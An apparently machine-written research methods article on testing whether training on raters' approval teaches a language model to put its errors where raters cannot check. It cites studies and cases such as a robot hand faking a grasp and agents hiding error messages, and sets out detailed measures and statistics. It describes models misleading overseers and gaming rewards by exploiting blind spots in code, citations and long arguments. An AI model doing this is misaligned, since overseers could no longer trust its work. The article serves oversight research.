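# Testing whether a trained model's errors gather where raters cannot check

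## What raters see and what training rewards

A large language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In a second stage of training, people, other models or simple programs judge its answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that answers like the approved ones become more likely. This stage does not penalize errors that the judges overlook. One proposed way to test whether it has taught a model to mislead its judges is to look at where the model's remaining errors lie. They may be mostly in places the judges cannot check, such as code too tangled to read or a citation nobody will open. If the same model showed no such pattern before the second stage, the judging may have caused it.

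### How a verdict becomes a reward

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response and draws one, so its answer to the same question can vary. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward, this rule is called a policy. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines a policy as a function from each state to a probability distribution over actions; for a chatbot, the state is the prompt and the action is the whole response. Training changes the probabilities, and a copy of the model saved at any point during training is called a checkpoint.

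A rater is a person, or a model standing in for one, whose judgement of an output supplies the reward. Human raters are often contractors, and they work fast. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (casilli.fr, 2025) quotes a newspaper interview with a rater of Google's AI products who had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes. A gold label is the best available verdict on an output, made by people with more time, expertise or tools than raters have. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that gold labels cost too much for training at scale. Most training on human judgement therefore uses raters' quick verdicts.

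Even raters who judge quickly can't score as many responses as training requires, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict what raters would say. Raters usually compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) sets out the usual assumption that each response has a hidden score r, and that the chance a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores.

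P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and a response with a two-point lead has about an 88% chance of being chosen. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable. A response's correctness affects the fit only to the extent that it influenced those choices.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, puts these pieces together. Lambert describes the classic recipe from OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022. The developers first taught a model the question-and-answer format on about 10,000 examples, then fitted a reward model to comparisons on 33,000 prompts, then let the model answer 31,000 prompts while an algorithm raised the probability of high-scoring responses. A penalty holds the model near its starting point, so that the quantity the algorithm maximises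 is

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where β sets how strict the penalty is. The model before the training under study is the baseline model, and its errors are the natural point of comparison for everything that comes after.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, accounted for rater mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Random mistakes average out over thousands of comparisons, but when nearly every rater overlooks an error for the same reason, the reward model fits the oversight as though it were a preference.

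### Answers a program can check

Some tasks need no rater because the result can be checked directly. A maths answer can be compared with the known result, and a code patch can be run against its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this as checking the outcome of an attempt without having to show the right path. Training on such checks is usually called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists its main domains as mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions backed by a database, and games. Developers now commonly use it alongside RLHF to train the same model.

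Automatic checking also allows an experimenter to take two copies of one model, train the first on raters' approval and the second on true correctness, and compare their errors. The second copy is called the ground-truth arm, but that name is accurate only to the extent that the check is reliable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* notes that a model can find solutions that pass the check without being correct, for instance by exploiting weak test cases. A check on only the final answer also gives full marks to a derivation that contains a false step but reaches the right number.

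Training increasingly uses judge models, which score responses against a list of criteria, as a middle ground between human raters and deterministic tests. A judge model counts as a rater and has its own blind spots. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training withstands a fair amount of error in these judges' scores, but its result concerns the trained model's overall performance, and the study does not characterise which judging errors cause which outcomes. A model could score well on average and still have its remaining errors clustered in one area.

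### One missed error, worked through

Suppose a prompt asks for a short program that returns the median of a list of numbers, and the policy writes a different version on each of three tries. Program A is correct. Program B returns the middle entry without sorting the list first. Program C sorts the list but always returns a single entry, even when the list has an even number of entries and the median is the average of the middle two. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, it returns 3 instead of 2.5.

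The rater tries only the list 3, 1, 2. A returns 2, B returns 1 and C returns 2. The rater approves A and C and rejects B, so the rewards are 1, 0 and 1, while the gold labels are right, wrong and wrong. One test is low but not unrealistically so, since the raters in a pilot study by Wen and colleagues wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

The penalised objective above has an exact solution, in which each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(reward/β). A and C have the same reward, so the same factor multiplies both. If the model was twice as likely to write A as C before training, it is twice as likely afterwards, and further training on those verdicts won't change the ratio. A real optimiser only approximates this solution, but the general result is clear enough. If the rater caught C's error one time in ten, C's average reward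 would drop to 0.9 and training would put some pressure against the error, a tenth as much as if the rater caught it every time.

In this example the missed error only ties with the correct answer, but a missed error can also be rated above a visible one. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, consider an assistant that installs software and can send its error messages somewhere the user never looks. A user who takes the absence of error messages as a good sign prefers the hidden failure to the visible one, and training reinforces that preference. They prove, for a simplified model of the rater, that RLHF under these conditions selects the policy whose work looks best to the rater. A rater who knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly could account for what was hidden, so that the work that looked best would also be the best, but Lang and colleagues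 call that case unrealistic.

### The hand that seemed to grasp

The best-known early case is from 2017 and doesn't involve language. Christiano and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, used human comparisons to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. For most of the tasks, contractors compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and typically took three to five seconds to choose. The instructions included the line "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." The method worked well. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

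The standard versions of the robot tasks penalise large torques (excessive twisting force at the joints). According to the paper's appendix, the team removed this penalty because a rater watching a video cannot see torque.

The grasping robot example comes from OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), not from the paper. A robot trained to grasp items learned to hold its manipulator between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen. The error was in depth, which the raters had no good way to judge from a flat picture. The team fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to estimate.

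The announcement is thin evidence because it gives only one clip and a few sentences, with no count of how often the hand hovered and no comparison with its behaviour earlier in training. It does show that such behaviour can arise, even in a very simple system. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, puts the hovering claw among early cases in which algorithms found high-scoring behaviour more or less by accident and training then reinforced it. The later cases in the same survey, in which coding agents find hidden tests and answer keys, are far more elaborate.

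A second failure from the same project looks similar but has a different cause. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes an agent that played Pong by knocking the ball back and forth without trying to win the point. Human feedback had stopped early in training, and the reward model was overrating situations no rater had judged. Anyone watching could have seen the problem, so more feedback was a sensible fix. More feedback of the same kind would not have fixed the robot hand's behavior, because the raters were already watching it and approving.

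### Three kinds of place that are hard to check

Raters of text also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct outputs. Polished writing makes errors harder to catch. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators skimmed and matched keywords when they should have been analysing, and that they filled in the gaps in fluent, well-structured answers themselves.

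Three kinds of places where raters cannot check a model's work recur in the evidence. One is code that a rater cannot read because it is long, its names are meaningless, or its logic jumps around. The rater then runs the program on a few inputs instead, and does not examine any behavior those inputs don't trigger.

Raters also cannot check a claim against a cited source they cannot open or will not read. The source may be behind a paywall, or it may be a 300-page report when the rater has ten minutes. A rater can quickly see that a reference looks genuine, but finding out whether it supports the sentence attached to it can take an afternoon.

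Raters can also miss errors in steps buried in a long argument. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people and six AI models on flawed chains of reasoning and found that both had more trouble spotting a missing premise than an inconsistency or a fabrication. So replacing the human rater with a model won't necessarily catch these errors.

How hard each of these places is to check depends on the rater and on the time and tools they have. For example, depth was hard to judge until somebody drew white lines on the picture.

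### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis is that when training on raters' approval has taught a model to mislead them, its errors are more concentrated in places the raters cannot check than the errors of the baseline model or of a copy trained on true correctness. Skew is the gap in error rate between hard-to-check and easy-to-check parts.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute come close to asserting this hypothesis. They argue that when AI agents do safety research, optimisation for human approval concentrates the agents' mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They base this argument on how training works and do not measure where errors fall. They also grant that many errors in current models' research are still fairly easy to catch, which would be unexpected if a strong version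 of the hypothesis were true.

Finding errors in hard-to-check places is not enough, because at least three other things put them there. Program C can illustrate all of them.

- Random mistakes. The faulty line may be a slip that could have fallen anywhere, and in a small sample a few such slips can look like a pattern.
- Harder work. Lists of even length are the fiddlier case, so a programmer with no rater at all would go wrong there more often. This is the difficulty confound.
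- The plain removal of visible errors. Training may have weeded out program B, which the rater caught, and left C as it was. All the surviving errors are then invisible ones, though training never moved an error anywhere. This is selective removal.

"Misleading" here means that raters approve wrong outputs, and it assumes no intent in the model. Training can instil a habit that nobody planned. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a harmless case in which successive models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins because OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards to creature metaphors when training for a "Nerdy" personality. Wen and colleagues call the misleading behaviour they study unintended, meaning that the developers did not intend it. Bowkis and colleagues also base their argument on agents that are not scheming. A habit of erring where raters cannot check could arise in the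 same way, and would be much harder to notice.

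## Measuring how hard each part of an output is to check

Gold labels show which parts of an output are wrong. To test whether those are also the parts raters cannot check, researchers have to score how easy every part is to check, including the parts the model got right. They have several ways to do this, but most measure something slightly different from what the test requires.

### A probability that depends on the rater

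Verifiability is the probability that a rater with stated time and tools notices an error in a given part of an output, if one is there:

V = P(rater flags the part | the part contains an error)

The condition after the bar separates verifiability from the error rate. For example, a name in a footnote may be nearly impossible to check but still always be correct.

Suppose 100 raters each have three minutes and no tools to check the false sentence "Two spacecraft have visited Neptune" (only Voyager 2 has). If 20 of them object, the sentence's verifiability is 0.2. With a search engine, perhaps 85 of the same raters would object, and the same sentence's verifiability would be 0.85.

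*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment close to this one, using claims people wrote to fool fact-checkers. Participants who saw only the claim judged 59% correctly. Those who also saw ten relevant Wikipedia paragraphs judged 73% correctly and took about two and a half minutes per claim. Half the claims were true, so these figures measure overall accuracy, not the share of false claims caught.

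A search engine can also make an error harder to catch. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which people who searched online about false news articles became more likely to believe them. In one experiment, the same people judged an article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly called it false, 17.6% switched to "true", while 5.8% of those who had believed it switched the other way. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sources. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports the opposite for false videos, which 104 viewers rated as less credible after searching. Whether a search engine makes a claim easier or harder to check therefore depends on what it returns for that claim.

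A detection rate also needs a false alarm rate beside it, because a rater who rejects everything catches every error. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to check answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong on purpose. One group had the full article, another had three retrieved paragraphs, and the last had an AI-written explanation of the answer. The study reports accuracy and the share of answers accepted, and some arithmetic recovers the detection rate:

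share of wrong answers caught = (accuracy − share accepted + 0.3) / 0.6

| What the rater had | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Seconds per correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | about 74% | about 9% | 45.8 |
| Three retrieved paragraphs | about 81% | about 16% | 33.0 |
| AI explanation | about 40% | about 2% | 25.4 |

Raters caught the most wrong answers when they had the retrieved paragraphs, but they also rejected more right answers, so some of that advantage may come from general suspicion. The explanations cut detection of wrong answers nearly in half, but overall accuracy changed little (80.8%, against 85.7% with the full article) because most answers were right and the raters accepted nearly every answer.

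### Planting errors and counting what raters catch

The most direct way to measure how hard a part is to check is to put an error into a correct version, show it to raters and count how many notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through eleven AI reviewing set-ups. The best set-up caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. The seven that none caught were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. Omissions are hard to score part by part, because the error isn't in any of the parts.

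The share caught also depends on how subtle the planted errors are. Litvak's first batch was too easy for the models, so he made the task harder, partly by deleting text. He did not count false alarms, and he does not know how closely his errors resemble the ones in real papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) accounts for false alarms by also having the AI reviewers read a clean copy of each paper. The other copies contain errors of four types (general, mathematical, numerical and citation) at three levels of severity. But the levels are only comparable within a type, so a "subtle" citation error may be much easier to spot than a "subtle" mathematical one. This is a serious problem for a test that compares different parts of an output. If the planter happens to write subtler errors for citations than for arithmetic, citations will appear harder to check.

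Planting the same kind of error everywhere, such as one changed number, reduces the problem but does not remove it. The experimenter also has to decide what counts as noticing. In *Who Thinks First?* (2026), 398 people judged 1,592 flawed passages. They spotted the flaw and classified it correctly in 38% to 45% of cases, depending on the help they had. In some other cases, they saw that something was wrong but misidentified it. A vague objection may be enough to lower a reward without showing where the error is.

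### Response time, and the obvious/elusive protocol

Response time is an ambiguous measure of how hard an item is to check, though researchers often treat a slow judgement as a sign of difficulty. People may answer slowly because the item is hard or because they read carefully, and they answer quickly both when an error is obvious and when they miss it completely. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people who took longer than the median of 34 seconds judged the truth of a text correctly 74.1% of the time, compared with 67.3% for faster answers. The study reports this difference descriptively, without a significance test.

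Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, combined accuracy with time. They had a model describe photographs in detail and told it to speculate boldly about anything unclear, which produced plenty of mistakes. Forty volunteers then looked at pairs of an image and a short description, with 15 seconds for each pair. A faulty description contained exactly one word that contradicted the image, and the volunteer had to find it. Correct descriptions were mixed in. Five people judged each item, and these rules sorted the errors:

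- An error is obvious if at least four of the five found it.
- It is elusive if two or fewer found it, or if three found it and the median response time was over 12 seconds.
- Anything else is neutral.

The result was 351 obvious errors and 219 elusive ones. In one picture, all the volunteers caught the false claim that the sky was cloudless, but only 20% caught the false claim that a boat was made of wood. The median response time for the boat claim was 2.3 seconds, so response time alone would have ranked it among the easiest items in the set.

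With only five judgements per item, the label on any single item is weak evidence. If 60% of people would catch a certain error, four or five of the five volunteers will catch it about 34% of the time, and two or fewer will catch it about 32% of the time, so chance could easily give the same error either label. Averages over hundreds of items can still be reliable.

*More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, a follow-up by Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), used 65 volunteers and a 20-second limit. Moving the 12-second threshold to anywhere between 8 and 16 seconds changed fewer than 5% of the labels. The exact threshold therefore matters little within that range, but using five judges still adds noise to the labels.

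### What checking costs

The effort of checking is easier to measure in money or computation than in human attention. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured an AI reviewer's effort by the number of lookups it made while checking short financial briefs, some of which contained one wrong figure. Each lookup showed one line of a company's accounts. *Sherlock* (2025) reports that adding a verifier to an AI system's work multiplied the cost by up to 53.

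Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the largest set of cost figures in *VEX-Bench*. They used seven language models and seven prompting methods to produce 5,880 misleading articles on 60 topics, then had an AI agent fact-check the usable ones using web search. Writing an article cost 1.45 US cents on average, and checking it cost 17.86 cents. Searches, at 2.5 cents each, made up about two thirds of the checking cost.

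Checking cost between 3.6 and 169 times as much as writing, depending on the model. Nearly all of that spread comes from differences in the cost of writing. Articles by Gemini 3.1 Pro cost 4.34 cents to write and 15.48 to check, while articles by Grok 4.1 Fast cost 0.13 cents to write and 21.60 to check. The checking costs differ by only about 40%, so the absolute cost of checking is a more useful measure of verifiability than the ratio.

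Even that number measures what the agent spent, not whether it found the error. An agent can spend a lot and still end with insufficient evidence. The costs also cover whole articles, so they don't show how much the agent spent on each sentence.

Huang and colleagues also scored each article from 1 to 5 on five scales, including how credible its sources looked and how much effort checking would take. An AI judge did most of the scoring, and two people scored 100 articles from the text alone for comparison. The scores measure how hard checking looks. Articles with higher effort scores tended to contain more claims that the agent could not settle, but the credibility scores had almost no relation to whether the claims held up.

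### Agreement and other shortcuts

Disagreement among raters is another possible measure, because a passage they disagree about may be hard to check. But raters can also agree because they all missed the same thing. For example, four out of five volunteers let the wooden boat through, so agreement was fairly high even though the answer was wrong.

Other shortcuts need no raters. A program can count the branches in a piece of code or test whether a citation's link opens, and these checks are quick enough to run on every output. But they can misjudge how hard an output is to check. A function with many branches can have its bug in a simple line, and a working link can lead to a source nobody has time to read. Shortcuts based on wording can also be swayed by phrases that add no content. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) tests for this by appending a neutral phrase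 such as "the document discusses" to a summary and seeing whether its factuality score changes. An automatic score of verifiability should likewise stay the same when such a phrase is added. A shortcut is worth using only after somebody has compared it with planted errors on the same kind of material.

### Error verifiability

The measures above mostly concern the claim itself. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measure whether a model's explanation helps a reader tell a right answer from a wrong one, which they call error verifiability. A rater first judges the answer alone and then judges it together with the explanation. The first verdict sorts the answers into four groups, and the score is the average accuracy of the second verdict across the groups, with equal weight for each:

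v_bal = ¼ (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP)

The table lists the four groups, with values for one model, Tulu 3.1 8B, on grade-school maths problems. The columns show two stages of its training, first fine-tuning on example answers and then preference training on compared pairs of answers.

| Group | Answer | First verdict | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v_FP | wrong | accepted | 0.717 | 0.602 |
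| v_TN | wrong | rejected | 0.872 | 0.824 |
| v_FN | right | rejected | 0.872 | 0.889 |
| v_TP | right | accepted | 0.955 | 0.977 |
| v_bal | | | 0.854 | 0.823 |

A rater who accepts everything scores 1 in two groups and 0 in the other two, for a v_bal of 0.5, however accurate the model is. The groups are weighted equally to keep such a rater from scoring well. The rows for wrong answers are the closest to verifiability as defined above, and the values in both fell after preference training. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made wrong explanations more convincing. But the model's accuracy also rose from 66% to 82% between the two stages, so the remaining wrong answers were on different and probably harder problems, which could also explain the drop.

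The raters in these experiments were three small commercial language models. Zhu and colleagues compared them with 19 undergraduates on 40 competition problems and found moderate agreement. The explanations did not help the students, who were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the explanation.

Two interventions raised the score. Both left the answer alone and rewrote the explanation.

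- Reflect-and-rephrase compares the response with several other responses to the same question and rewrites the explanation to bring out the disagreements. It raised v_bal by 0.024 to 0.083 on two sets of maths problems, but it did not work reliably on factual questions.
- Oracle-rephrase has a stronger model check each claim and inserts a visible note beside the doubtful ones. It raised v_bal by 0.026 to 0.086 on two sets of factual questions.

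Rewriting explanations in a more formal, more structured or simpler style gave mixed results and lowered the score on grade-school maths for all three models tested. Making them sound less certain typically raised the score by less than 0.02. The two methods that worked both added information not in the original explanation.

### Answers, claims, steps and lines

Each of these measures needs a unit. The whole answer is the easiest unit to label, but the label doesn't show where the error is. The natural unit in code is the line, but the program that computes a median and fails on lists of even length has no wrong line, because it lacks a branch for those lists. In a derivation, one false step can make ten later steps wrong even though they follow from it correctly, and someone must decide whether to count one error or eleven.

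For ordinary prose, researchers usually split the text into claims. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." One existing tool counts this as a single claim and another as three. If only the year is wrong, the sentence's error rate is 100% with the first tool and 33% with the second. A splitter that divides plain statements finely but leaves dense technical ones whole would by itself create a gap in measured error rates between easy and hard passages. Splitting also has no natural stopping point. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) shows that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" splits into two claims, and that further splitting eventually yields "California exists."

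*Core* (2024) raises the concern that a model could improve its factual score by stating obvious facts or repeating safe ones. Such padding is easy to check and nearly always true, so it would also lower the error rate in the easy-to-check parts of an output and make the hard-to-check parts look worse by comparison. Merging repeated claims, as the TriQua method does, removes only some of this padding.

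Splitting a paragraph into separate claims can also remove its error. "She took the drug" and "She recovered" may both be true, while the paragraph they came from falsely implies that the drug cured her. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, warns that a split can preserve truth but lose what readers would infer. Errors can also be missed when claims are left whole. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that an automatic checker accepted compound claims when the evidence supported only part of them.

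People also check a claim differently when they see it on its own. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people fact-checked articles with software that suggested claims to examine. They settled about six claims each in an average of 24 minutes, and they had picked out nearly half of the highlighted claims themselves. A rater with ten minutes and a long answer will not get to most of it. Raters should therefore read the whole output, as they do in training, and the experimenter should divide it into units only when counting the errors they caught.

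### What the subject fixes and what the model controls

A claim can be hard to check because of its subject or because of how the model writes it. An outsider cannot check a claim about a company's unpublished accounts, however clearly the model words it, but training can change how the model writes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) showed people records of an AI agent's work. Participants missed small but consequential errors when the record was a long list of steps and summaries. A redesigned display reduced the time they spent finding errors. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that when an answer marked its uncertainty for each relation, people searched the web about twice as often when the answer was wrong as when it was right. Without these marks, their checking did not differ significantly between right and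 wrong answers.

To separate difficulty caused by the writing from difficulty caused by the subject, an editor independent of the model can rewrite each part in a plain standard form, keeping the content and any error in it. Raters then score both versions. If they catch the error 30% of the time in the original and 70% of the time in the rewrite, the writing accounts for 40 points of the original 70% miss rate and the subject for the other 30. The method is imperfect because the editor may unknowingly expose or hide an error. In Zhu and colleagues' maths experiments, simplified rewrites made wrong answers harder to catch in some cases.

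Researchers need scores for both the plain and the original versions. Training could move errors into subjects that are hard to check, which the scores for the plain versions would reveal. It could also leave the errors where they were and surround them with denser writing, which only the scores for the original versions would show. In their follow-up reinforcement learning experiment, Pang and colleagues gave each question a fixed score from human judgements and ran a separate blinded test of the new descriptions the trained models wrote.

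### Who does the scoring

Having the model under test label which parts of its answer are hard to check would make the test circular. A model is likely to label the parts it is unsure of as hard, and it makes more errors in those parts, so errors would gather in the "hard" parts whatever the training had done. The model's labels can also hide a real pattern. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) points out that a model that checks its own work cannot detect the errors it makes consistently. It would probably label the parts containing those errors as easy.

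Human raters can introduce the same problem. If researchers define a hard place as one where raters missed this model's errors, every error the raters missed is in a hard place by definition. The scores have to come from other material, such as planted errors, and from people who don't know where the model went wrong. Planted errors also help with very difficult material, where gold labels become unreliable, because the experimenter knows of at least one error for certain.

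Using a different model as the judge helps if its blind spots are different. Litvak planned his benchmark with Claude, which was also among the systems he tested, and an error Claude can generate may be one it can also detect. The three Claude entries caught between 52 and 60 errors, so any advantage was not decisive. Comparison with human judgements is the safeguard, but so far it has involved few people, with 19 students in one study and two annotators in another. The people who do the scoring should have the same skills, time and tools as the raters who supply the reward, rather than being experts, because those raters' blind spots are the ones that matter.

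### A five-claim answer, scored

Suppose a model answers a question about a bus lane in an invented town with the five claims in the table below. A specialist corrects the answer and keeps the corrections secret. The experimenters then make five copies of the corrected answer, each with an error planted in one claim, plus a clean copy. If they change a journey time in claim 2, they must also adjust the percentage in claim 3, or raters will catch the error by arithmetic. Twenty raters read each copy for three minutes without tools, and another twenty read it with a search engine. These are invented results:

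| Claim | Caught, no tools | Caught, with search | False alarms, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The lane opened in March 2019. | 5% | 85% | 0% |
| 2. The average journey fell from 24 minutes to 18. | 10% | 45% | 10% |
| 3. That is a fall of 25%. | 70% | 70% | 5% |
| 4. The council's 300-page report credits the lane. | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| 5. The averages leave out days with roadworks. | 5% | 5% | 5% |

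With the dividing line at 50%, only claim 3 is easy to check without tools. The search engine makes claim 1 easy too. It doesn't help with claim 5, which depends on unpublished data, and raters flag that claim equally often whether it is right or wrong. Claim 2 could fall on either side of the line. Nine of 20 raters caught its error, which is consistent with a true rate from about 26% to 66%, so it is better to keep the measured rate than to assign the claim to a category.

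The specialist then reveals that the model's original answer was wrong only on claim 4. For raters with a search engine, that is one error in three hard claims and none in two easy ones, or one error in four hard claims if the two journey times in claim 2 count separately. One answer can't show whether errors gather in the hard claims, and scoring it took 240 readings of three minutes each, or twelve hours of rater time. Because scoring takes this long, researchers would have to score a sample of each kind of claim and apply the averages to the rest.

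## Defining the skew and testing for it across checkpoints

With a thousand scored answers instead of one, researchers can compare error rates between the hard-to-check and easy-to-check parts. They then need a scale to measure the gap and a baseline to compare it with.

### Three ways to express the gap

Let h be the error rate in hard-to-check parts and e the error rate in easy-to-check parts. The skew can be any of the following:

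- the difference in error rates, h − e
- the ratio of error rates, h / e
- the log odds ratio, ln[h / (1 − h)] − ln[e / (1 − e)]

The odds of an error are the chance of an error divided by the chance of none, so an error rate of 20% means odds of 0.25. The log odds ratio is zero when the hard parts have the same error rate as the rest, and positive when their error rate is higher.

All three scales use errors per part checked. The share of a model's errors that lie in hard parts is a poor substitute, because it rises when the model writes more hard parts or makes fewer errors in easy parts. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), reinforcement learning cut a model's wrong attempts from 1,378 to 480, and the number of errors of every type fell. Factual errors fell fastest, so mathematical errors dominated the attempts that were still wrong. Someone who looked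 only at those attempts might conclude that training had made the model worse at algebra.

### A worked test

Suppose researchers score 1,000 outputs in each cell of the table below, with one part from each output. The error counts are invented.

| | Errors, easy parts | Errors, hard parts | Difference | Ratio | Log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | 200 | 400 | 20 points | 2.0 | 0.98 |
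| After training on approval | 100 | 380 | 28 points | 3.8 | 1.71 |

The log odds ratio rises by 0.73. To find the standard error of that change, the researchers add the reciprocals of the number of wrong and right outputs in every cell and take the square root:

√(1/200 + 1/800 + 1/400 + 1/600 + 1/100 + 1/900 + 1/380 + 1/620) ≈ 0.16

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.41 to 1.04, so the change is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in error rates also grows by 8 points (standard error 2.7), and the ratio nearly doubles. Almost all of the change comes from the easy parts, where errors halved.

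This result doesn't yet implicate the raters, because training on true correctness can widen the gap too. The quantity of interest is therefore the change in skew under raters' approval minus the change in the ground-truth arm:

(skew after approval training − baseline skew) − (skew after ground-truth training − baseline skew)

Suppose the ground-truth arm makes 110 errors in easy parts and 310 in hard parts. Its log odds ratio is 1.29, up 0.31 from the baseline, which leaves 0.73 − 0.31 = 0.42 to attribute to the raters. That estimate has a standard error of about 0.17 and an interval from 0.08 to 0.76. The researchers would need about 2,600 outputs per cell to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3.

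Both copies start from the same checkpoint, so the baseline skew cancels out and the estimate is 1.71 − 1.29. Sampling a separate baseline for each copy would only add noise, and here it would widen the interval enough to include zero. The baseline is still needed to tell whether approval training raised the skew or ground-truth training lowered it.

Economists call this design a triple difference, and *Triple Difference Designs with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2025) reports that more than one in twenty papers in top economics journals in 2025 used it. *Improving causal inference in interrupted time series analysis* (2026) explains that the final figure is unbiased only if any bias in one comparison affects the other equally. Unlike two released models from different companies, two copies of one model trained on the same prompts for the same number of steps come close to meeting that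 condition. Adjusting for the released models' differences afterwards is also harder than it looks, because *Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators* (Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna, 2025) shows that the simple subtraction and the usual regression generally fail when the comparison depends on such adjustments.

### The same test as a regression

A logistic regression, which models the log odds of an outcome as a sum of effects, gives the same estimate and can handle more detailed data. Let H be 1 for a hard part and 0 for an easy one, T be 1 after training and 0 before, and R be 1 for the arm trained on raters' approval and 0 for the ground-truth arm.

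log odds of an error = b0 + b1·H + b2·T + b3·R + b4·H·T + b5·H·R + b6·T·R + b7·H·T·R

| Coefficient | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| b0 | Log odds of an error in the baseline's easy parts | −1.39 |
| b1 | Baseline skew | 0.98 |
| b2 | Change in easy parts under ground-truth training | −0.70 |
| b3 | Difference between the arms' easy parts before training | 0 |
| b4 | Change in skew under ground-truth training | 0.31 |
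| b5 | Difference between the arms' skews before training | 0 |
| b6 | Extra change in easy parts under approval training | −0.11 |
| b7 | Extra change in skew under approval training | 0.42 |

The arms begin as the same model, so b3 and b5 are zero and researchers can leave them out. The answer to the main question is b7. Coefficients like these are easy to misread. *Inappropriate Evaluation of Effect Modifications Based on Categorical Outcomes*, a review of medical trials, judged that at least 39 of the 41 articles with nonlinear models had interpreted their interaction coefficients inappropriately.

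Researchers can also use measured verifiability V in the regression instead of sorting parts into two groups. They replace H with 1 − V, and b7 then compares a part where raters never catch an error with one where they always do. This version assumes that log odds change linearly with verifiability, which researchers should check by plotting error rates for several bands of V.

### Repeated prompts

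The standard error of 0.16 assumes that the outputs are independent. But researchers often sample several answers to each prompt, and a model that gets one answer wrong is likely to get the others wrong too. Suppose each cell contains ten answers to each of 100 prompts, with different prompts in every cell, and answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. The variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as large, and the standard error rises to 0.38. With the same counts, the interval for the 0.73 change runs from −0.01 to 1.46, which includes zero, so the change could be due to chance.

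Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this problem on real benchmarks. On a reading test where many questions share a passage, standard errors that accounted for the grouping were 3.05 times as large as the naive ones. On another reading test the ratio was only 1.10, so researchers can't apply a fixed correction and have to calculate clustered standard errors for their own data.

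Giving every model the same prompts has the opposite effect. A prompt that is difficult for the baseline is usually difficult for the trained model as well, and much of that shared variation disappears in the subtraction. Miller gives this formula for paired scores:

SE(A − B)² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 · SE(A) · SE(B) · correlation

In the worked test, the two skews have standard errors of 0.10 and 0.12. A correlation of 0.5 between them would reduce the standard error of the change from 0.16 to 0.11. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, reports that on a coding benchmark with 164 questions, two models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing. Pairing lowers that threshold to 8 points, and doing both pairing and averaging over many answers per question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

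A bootstrap can handle both grouping and pairing. The researchers draw prompts at random with replacement, take every answer to each drawn prompt from every copy of the model, and recalculate the skews. They repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that resamples whole groups in this way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds a check that runs the whole analysis on two sets of answers from the same model, where any change must be noise.

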